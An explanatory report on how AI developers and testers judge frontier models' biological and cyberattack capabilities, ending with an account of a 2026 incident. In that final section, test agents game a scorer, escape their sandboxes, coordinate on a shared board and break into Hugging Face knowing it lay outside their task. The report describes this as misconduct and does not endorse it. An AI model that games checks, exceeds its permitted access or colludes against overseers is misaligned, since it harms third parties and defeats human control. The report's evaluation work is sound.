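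Astra passed none of the four current tests for the Critical level. The tests are about designing something new, and each requires the model to predict the results of biological experiments. In one, it ranks variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy by how well they assemble. Astra scored 0.53, where 1 is a perfect ranking, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold is 0.60, and a simple method based on a freely available program scores 0.29. Astra fell further short on two other tests, scoring 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, its best result was 12.58 and the threshold was 9.40. OpenAI calls all these thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

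OpenAI is also retiring two older tests for the Critical level. In one, the model had to identify which proteins in each set of five bind to a target, without being told that exactly one did. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out the number from a label the testers had left in the software. A model can therefore score higher by learning about the test, without knowing more biology.

### What should a refusal count as?

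OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and many test questions resemble such requests. If testers count a refusal as a failure, a model with good safeguards will appear to lack the knowledge being tested. That would distort the result, because the threshold is supposed to measure ability before safeguards.

On the 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent with refusals counted as failures and 90 percent with them counted as successes. These scores imply that it answered about 38 questions correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or avoided the other 16. Leaving out those 16, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra therefore exceeds the 80 percent threshold unless refusals count as failures.

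OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. That makes sense for deciding whether to add safeguards, but it makes models hard to compare, because a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability.

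A better solution is to test a version of the model that has not learned to refuse. OpenAI did this for the newer Critical tests, and Anthropic did it for several of its evaluations. But Anthropic found that its "helpful-only" version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and it suspects that some of the model's other weaknesses were worse in that version than in the final one.

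### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

All of the tests in the biological and chemical section of Astra's system card are about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats are more severe. But skill in biology isn't a good guide to skill in chemistry, since a chemical weapon requires different equipment and practical skills.

Anthropic asks specialists in chemical weapons defence to test its models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, it reports ratings from three chemistry experts on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave the model a 3, meaning that it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0, meaning that it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Three ratings this far apart don't establish how helpful the model is. The difference might come from the model itself, the scenarios the experts chose or how well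 each of them used the model.

### Novices at a computer

Trials with people can test whether a model's knowledge helps novices. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a review of seven AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The review listed no such trial by the other six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Zhipu AI.

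Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. But the groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could have changed the result. The graders also could not tell from a good plan whether its author could have carried it out.

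Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, ran a larger study with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one task under one condition. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

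AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but this figure seems to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. In the exception, every participant received the key scientific paper, so people without AI no longer had to find it.

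People's scores can be compared with models' scores because the study included the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The conditions were not identical, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Who took the virology test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI models of 2025 | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 55.8% |
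| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

The novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. More surprisingly, the AI models often did better alone than with a novice. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much a novice gets from it, because people ignore some of its good answers or ask poor questions.

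The study also had weaknesses that could have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew whether they had AI, the ten who alternated did so in a fixed pattern instead of at random, and a few found some of the questions posted online. These problems probably don't explain a gap as large as 5 versus 17 percent. The bigger limitation is that the study didn't require any laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

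In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off.

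The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no human help. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

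Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after they had seen the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

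The participants' experience in the study helps explain why the effect was so much smaller than on computer tasks. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from written instructions. Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, so the difference between the two studies probably comes more from the tasks and the participants than from the models.

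The trial is still far from a test of weapon-making. Participants did the tasks separately, in a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, which would have made success easier than in reality. However, a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

The result surprised the biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) who had tried to predict it. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 12 percent of the other group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only a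 judgement, but no trial could directly measure how laboratory success changes the risk of an outbreak.

### How many people a trial needs

The laboratory trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Suppose AI doubles novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent, which many people would call a substantial effect. In groups of 76, that means about four successes without AI and eight with it, a difference that luck alone can easily produce.

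Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. A standard formula then gives the number of people needed in each group:

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The expression in the first brackets measures how much results vary by chance, and the last expression is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. The trial would need about 860 people in all, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

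Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 19 and 40 percent, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The rates they found were much lower, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their result is good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

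Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because much of the cost is fixed. A company that spends billions on AI could afford this. Time is a bigger problem, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial.

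A METR author suggests running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. If a trial then showed more uplift than expected, companies could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released. They could not do this for a model whose weights were public.

### Results for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. The model scored 58 percent on the virology test, far above the experts' average of 22.1 percent, which Anthropic uses as its mark for a notable score. OpenAI's mark is roughly the experts' 80th percentile, so a score of 25 percent would raise concern at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Mythos 5.1 also narrowly exceeded Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two long virology planning tasks, scoring 0.81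 and 0.87.

The results for new weapons are harder to interpret, because Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests but Anthropic still concluded that it was below the threshold. In one test, models study measurements of unfamiliar genetic sequences, predict the measurements for other sequences and design better ones. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. It outperformed 90 percent of them at prediction and 75 percent at design.

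Anthropic and OpenAI also each use a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics about the gene-therapy virus. The tests use different data and scoring, so they can't show which company's model is better, but the companies also judge the results very differently. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, using only its own knowledge, beats a simple use of a freely available program, which Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI's threshold is about twice the same program's score on its version of the test. Astra scored much higher than the program but fell short of that threshold.

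Anthropic put more weight on people's experience with the model. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for advice at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes presented guesses as facts. Experts could catch these errors, but less knowledgeable users tended to carry them into later work.

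Anthropic also commissioned an exercise that comes close to testing whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist's team beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure.

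This suggests that the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise, at least on paper. Most participants also thought the task would have been impossible without it. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Five teams are also too few to show that generalists do as well as specialists.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, whose results in these tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a newer model with two versions. The public version again has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use the other version.

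Less evidence is available for Google's Gemini models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a result below the alert threshold for Google DeepMind's CBRN "Uplift Level 1". The tests included multiple-choice questions and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they were broader than OpenAI's. But the result is more than a year old and a poor guide to newer models.

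### Which parts of the definitions have tests?

The tests cover some parts of each definition much better than others.

| Limit | What the tests address | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line, design clause | Predicting and designing biological sequences | Whether experts or states design weapons better with a model |
| Beijing red line, conventions clause | Some laboratory steps that production might require | The purpose of the work, stockpiling, and most of chemistry |
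| OpenAI, High | Troubleshooting knowledge; novices' laboratory work with older models | Whether novices can make a known threat with Astra; chemistry |
| OpenAI, Critical, with an expert | Predicting the results of experiments | Whether an expert achieves more with the model |
| OpenAI, Critical, without people | Biological work on a computer | The full cycle of physical laboratory work |
| Anthropic, non-novel | Virology knowledge, planning and expert ratings | Whether novices can make and deploy a weapon |
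| Anthropic, novel | Sequence design, expert ratings and a team exercise | Whether a team could carry out its plan |
| Google DeepMind, TCL and CCL | Knowledge about all four kinds of weapon | How much expected harm the model adds |

The laboratory trial fits OpenAI's High threshold best. Its participants were close to OpenAI's idea of a novice, and the group without AI had roughly the tools available in 2021, which is OpenAI's baseline. However, applying the result to Astra would require repeating the trial with Astra.

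The evidence is weakest for the red line's main concern, which is a model helping any actor design a weapon. A model might halve the time a government laboratory needs to design one, and none of these tests would detect that. Tests with beginners and written questions can't measure how much time a model saves experienced scientists, and OpenAI's design tests measure only what the model does on its own. The ratings from Anthropic's experts are closer to what the signers had in mind, but they are opinions from a small panel, without a comparison group.

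Anthropic's judgements suggest that a model can cross the red line and still fall below the company's threshold for new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below that threshold, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If that uplift includes help with design, it would almost certainly count as a substantial increase in ability. Whether the released model crossed the line would then depend on its safeguards. In August, Anthropic cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programs, and warned that advanced models could speed these up.

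Researchers could study this by giving experienced scientists a harmless design problem and comparing those who have a model with those who don't. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, work this close to weapons research needs stricter oversight, and there is no agreed procedure to judge a new design's success against.

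## How do testers judge whether a model can attack protected systems by itself?

Testers let a model attack a copy of real software in a sealed laboratory, and a program checks whether it got in. Weapons capabilities can't be tested this directly. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity mainly because the model broke into a browser and an operating system without expert guidance. But Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition therefore depends partly on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. The cyberattack red line doesn't require a hardened target, but it does require serious financial losses or equivalent harm, which none of these tests measures.

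### Why hacking is easier to test than weapon-making

Testers can let a model try to break into a computer they own, which can run the same software that real victims use, whereas they can't let a model make a pathogen to see whether it works. They often hide a "flag", a secret string of characters, where only an intruder could read it. If the model's output contains the flag, the testers know it broke in, whatever method it used.

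Testers also don't need to compare volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't, because the cyberattack red line and OpenAI's Critical threshold both concern what a model can do alone. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends instead on how much a model helps attackers. The Frontier Model Forum lists controlled trials with people as one way to measure that help, but the tests of Astra described here all measured the model by itself.

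A flag proves that the model got in, but not that it did so as the testers intended. For ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges built on known flaws, OpenAI used a second AI system to confirm that the model had exploited the intended flaw rather than found a shortcut. It also kept the test computers offline, partly to make it harder for a model to break out of the test.

### Astra's perfect score

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and must turn the flaw into an exploit. A program awards credit for 16 signs of progress, the last being that the exploit makes the computer run any instructions the attacker chooses.

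The scoring is generous because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full credit. A model with a 50 percent chance on each attempt would get full credit for about 97 percent of the flaws, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeded on every attempt.

OpenAI was more worried that Astra's training data might have described these flaws. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from the following year that it recalled from training. Real attackers also use published flaws, which works well against victims who haven't updated their software. But success with published flaws is not evidence that a model can break into a system whose owner has installed every fix.

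OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period Astra's training data covers. Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that the testers hadn't known about. Astra's published scores come from tests with the special access OpenAI gives security professionals, so they do not show what an ordinary user gets.

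The new version reduces the problem of memory, but it still mostly tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else found. The first condition for Critical requires the model to find the flaws too. Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing that. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded in 10 challenges and Sol in 1. OpenAI points out that this software is only a first layer of protection, with stronger barriers behind it.

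### Two trials under expert supervision

The most important evidence for the Critical rating comes from trials in which Astra had to break into widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's security experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer Astra's research. Astra received the goal, the software's source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

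In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

In the other trial, Astra attacked the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours it could turn an ordinary user's account into one with complete control of the machine. A criminal would first need another way to run programs on the computer before using such an attack.

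These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days without human help. The experts stepped in once to tell the model to attack the official browser instead, but they didn't explain how. Access to the source code made the work easier, though real attackers also have it when a product is open source.

It is much less clear how far the results generalise. OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations of this kind but gives the outcome of only two. It withholds the products' names and configurations because some systems may not have been fixed yet. This is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the targets were. OpenAI's two accounts of the operating system trial also differ slightly. On 1 September it wrote that Astra had combined multiple flaws, but the system card, published two days later, attributes the finished exploit to one. The difference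 matters a little because an attacker who needs several flaws has usually met stronger defences.

### What Irregular found

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for their developers. Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), described it as working closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is an outside tester but not a fully independent one. Irregular's main test of Astra used 226 challenges involving real phones, databases, browsers and other systems.

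In the challenges that Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes, the testers plant no flaws and do not tell the model where to look. They set its starting point, tools, budget and goal, such as reading a protected file, but let it choose its method. Before any model starts, they estimate each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly experts have already examined it.

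Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for Sol. The results by difficulty were less tidy:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did worse on Easy challenges than on any others except Elite. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction may be wrong, so it looks at the pattern across the whole set and revises its estimates afterwards.

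Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it might seem. If it had a one in five chance of solving each, it would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. That success rate would be alarming against the best-protected systems in the world, and a test this small could easily miss it.

Astra's successes varied greatly in seriousness. It found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database. The flaw would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Astra also found a much less serious flaw in an up-to-date phone, which would let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

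Astra also took control of a browser's code engine in Irregular's tests, but the testers had turned off the sandbox around it. Under normal settings, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra escaped it in OpenAI's trial. These findings are compatible because the testers used different set-ups and perhaps different browsers. The software security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, rightly cautioned readers not to conflate Irregular's results with those from other evaluations.

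Time may explain part of the difference. OpenAI let Astra work on one browser for 41 hours in total, with dozens of helpers, while Irregular gives every model a fixed budget for each challenge. Well-funded attackers would choose OpenAI's approach, but Irregular's is better for comparing models, because a model that succeeds with ten times the budget isn't necessarily more skilled.

Irregular also tested longer operations with several stages. Astra completed 9 of 10 such scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for Sol. But in separate tests of evasion, which matters a great deal when somebody is watching the network, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and Sol 51 percent.

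### Whole networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. A range tests a complete attack better than a single piece of software does, because the model has to explore the network, move from one machine to the next and reach a final goal.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network. AISI estimated that the work would take a human 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but it started with access to the network, which had no security staff, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

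Mythos Preview had failed on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, but in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10. The two strongest models almost always succeeded on the longest of AISI's shorter tasks, which would take experts up to 12 hours. AISI could no longer measure the upper limit of their abilities, even with a strict limit on how much text they could process.

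AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers had considered likely threats and had the design reviewed for security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger controls than The Last Ones and that the testers did not plant a way in.

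GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took over the network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

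The test was easier than a real attack on a similar company because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team probably matters most, given how little Astra had improved in Irregular's evasion tests. Twelve successes also show that the model can beat this network reliably, but not that it would beat twelve different networks. Still, eight months earlier the best model had beaten a much weaker network less than a third of the time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

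All three models in the Zero Energy test came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, so there is no comparison yet with the newest models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. A missing score or a developer's silence is not a good reason to think those models are less capable. In May, Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's best model on AISI's ranges.

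### How hardened is "hardened"?

OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra clearly produced working zero-day exploits in real software, but there is disagreement about whether it did so in "many" systems and whether those systems were "hardened" and "critical".

"Hardened" could mean that a system has the normal protections of a current official release, in which case Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system both count. It could also mean that the system has every available protection, which seems closer to what Irregular means by "fully hardened". Irregular found nothing that counts by that standard. A bank might also require trained staff to watch the system day and night, and none of the trials by OpenAI or AISI met that requirement.

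| Target | Protections | What made it easier | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's browser | Those of the official release | Source code supplied | Full break-in after 41 hours |
| OpenAI's operating system | A hardened configuration | Source code supplied; attack starts from a user account | Full control within 12 hours |
| Irregular's browser engine | Those inside the engine | Sandbox turned off | Control of one process |
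| Irregular's fully hardened targets | Stronger than its other targets | Not specified | No success |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Reviewed design, stronger controls | No security team watching | Success in every completed run |

The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement, even among its own members, about what counts as best practice in security. Meta has offered one of the clearer definitions. One of its cyber thresholds concerns a company network with best-practice protection, such as installing all available fixes and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Testers could check for both measures. OpenAI gives no such list, so two equally careful testers could disagree about whether the same browser is protected.

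The word "many" is also a problem, because OpenAI describes two successful trials against hardened products, and two is not many in ordinary English. Adding the zero-days that Irregular found would help only if those targets were hardened. OpenAI presumably reasoned that browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software, so a model that can break into one of each could probably break into plenty of other products. That inference is sensible, but nobody has counted how many other products the model can break into.

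"Critical systems" could mean power stations and hospitals, or any software on which a great deal depends, such as a browser, which displays hospital records as well as ordinary web pages. OpenAI evidently chose the broader meaning. Under the narrower one, a tester would need to see Astra attack the specialized equipment in a power station, and neither of the expert-supervised trials included such equipment.

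On balance, OpenAI's rating was reasonable, because a company deciding whether to apply its strictest safeguards should resolve these doubts cautiously. But a critic who insisted on fully hardened targets could have rated the model only High on the same evidence. The broad reading, which OpenAI appears to have used, also awkwardly implies that Mythos Preview may have reached Critical five months before Astra, because of the zero-days it exploited.

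OpenAI's second condition is about carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets. The evidence for this was weaker when OpenAI announced the rating, since its two main trials each involved a single product. Zero Energy has since strengthened the evidence. But success on a range with no planted route does not prove that the strategy was new, because a model can find its own way through a network using entirely familiar techniques.

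### From a flaw to a financial loss

Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Irregular notes that the faulty code may not run on a particular victim's system, or that the attacker may have no way to reach it.

Completing an attack is a separate achievement, and causing a loss is another. The tests cover them very unevenly:

| Test | Finding new flaws | Completing an attack | Causing financial loss |
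|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Not required | One stage | Not measured |
| OpenAI's expert-supervised trials | Yes | Break-in to one product | Not measured |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | In many challenges | Up to a set goal, such as reading a file | Not measured |
| AISI's Zero Energy | A route in, though not necessarily a new flaw | Takeover of a network | Not measured |

Much of the evidence for the Critical rating comes from ExploitBench and other tests of individual flaws. These tests are only indirect evidence about the red line, because the red line is about executing damaging attacks.

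Real losses from a cyberattack depend heavily on the victim, so a laboratory that built an imitation bank and counted the imitation money a model moved would learn little about them. Suppose a model makes the same attack on two similar factories, wiping every computer. The factory with good backups loses $20,000 in overtime for the staff who restore the computers, and the factory with no backups loses $20 million.

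The kind of crime also matters. An attacker who controls a whole network can do great damage just by deleting data. Stealing money takes further steps, such as getting a payment past a bank's fraud checks and moving the money before anyone reverses the payment. Neither AISI's ranges nor OpenAI's two trials tested those steps.

Testers can still estimate losses from what they do measure. Suppose someone spends $50 aiming a model at each of 1,000 companies, or $50,000 in total. If only ten attacks work and each causes a $500,000 loss, the damage is $5 million. Real attacks might cost more, and the success rate is a guess, but when attempts are this cheap, a model can cause serious losses even if defenders stop 99 percent of them.

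This makes Zero Energy better evidence about the red line than the trials behind Astra's Critical rating. The doubts about "hardened" and about new techniques don't matter here, and both Astra models repeatedly took over a reasonably secure company network with no human help. Many real companies have weaker security and nobody monitoring their networks at night. With its safeguards off, a model that can do this could very likely cause at least one of them a serious loss.

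## Did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion cross the cyberattack red line?

The intrusion was an autonomous cyberattack by almost any definition, but the published evidence does not show that it caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". However, the red line prohibits the ability to cause such harm, and the AI agents gained enough control of Hugging Face's systems that they could very probably have caused serious losses. If so, the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the attack crossed the line. The companies' cyber thresholds measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so they gave little warning that a model would attack a real company without being asked.

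### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models on the ExploitGym hacking challenges, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work switched off. Tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model using software tools, ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

Many of the challenges were impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model has ever solved about 22 percent of them, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that could not pass by legitimate means looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, then used the service to reach the internet and as a shared message board.

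| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its internal network; staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
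| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with safeguards.

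OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents were also breaking into its own infrastructure. An alert on 19 July led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Some of the agents active that day ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### Corrections to the early accounts

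Early reports named the cloud company Modal as another victim. Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, so the usual account that they wanted to steal test answers is also incomplete. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the passing answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The motive doesn't affect whether the intrusion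 crossed the red line, but it matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

In the transcripts, agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it because it would help the group. This is evidence against another suggestion Forlini made in July, that the models might not have considered their work cheating.

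The investigators' account also has limits. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the extent of the damage, and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on Sol, one of the models that took part, to read most of them. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of why agents acted as they did.

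### Was it an autonomous cyberattack?

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw against one assigned program. They chose the target, found the way in and divided the work, with some assigning tasks to others. This satisfies even the strictest meaning of "autonomously", in which no human sets the goal.

The agents carried out the attack on their own, even though people had made it easier. OpenAI's staff gave the agents hacking tasks and turned off safeguards, and Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed online.

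A better objection is that the red line concerns an "AI system", whereas hundreds of agents running on two models carried out this attack. If each agent is a separate system, perhaps none of them executed the whole attack. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one agent running on the prototype, although that agent could use what others had posted. Counting the agents separately also seems artificial, since anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

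The term "cyberattack" is easier to apply. The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter a company's private systems, and they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running a command there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous system, and the company reported it to law enforcement.

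OpenAI can't easily argue that safeguards kept this system within the red line, because even if isolation counts as part of the system, the agents escaped it.

### Were the losses serious?

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also took some private data and stored parts of it in public repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns that such findings are limited, because a company can only report what its surviving logs contain.

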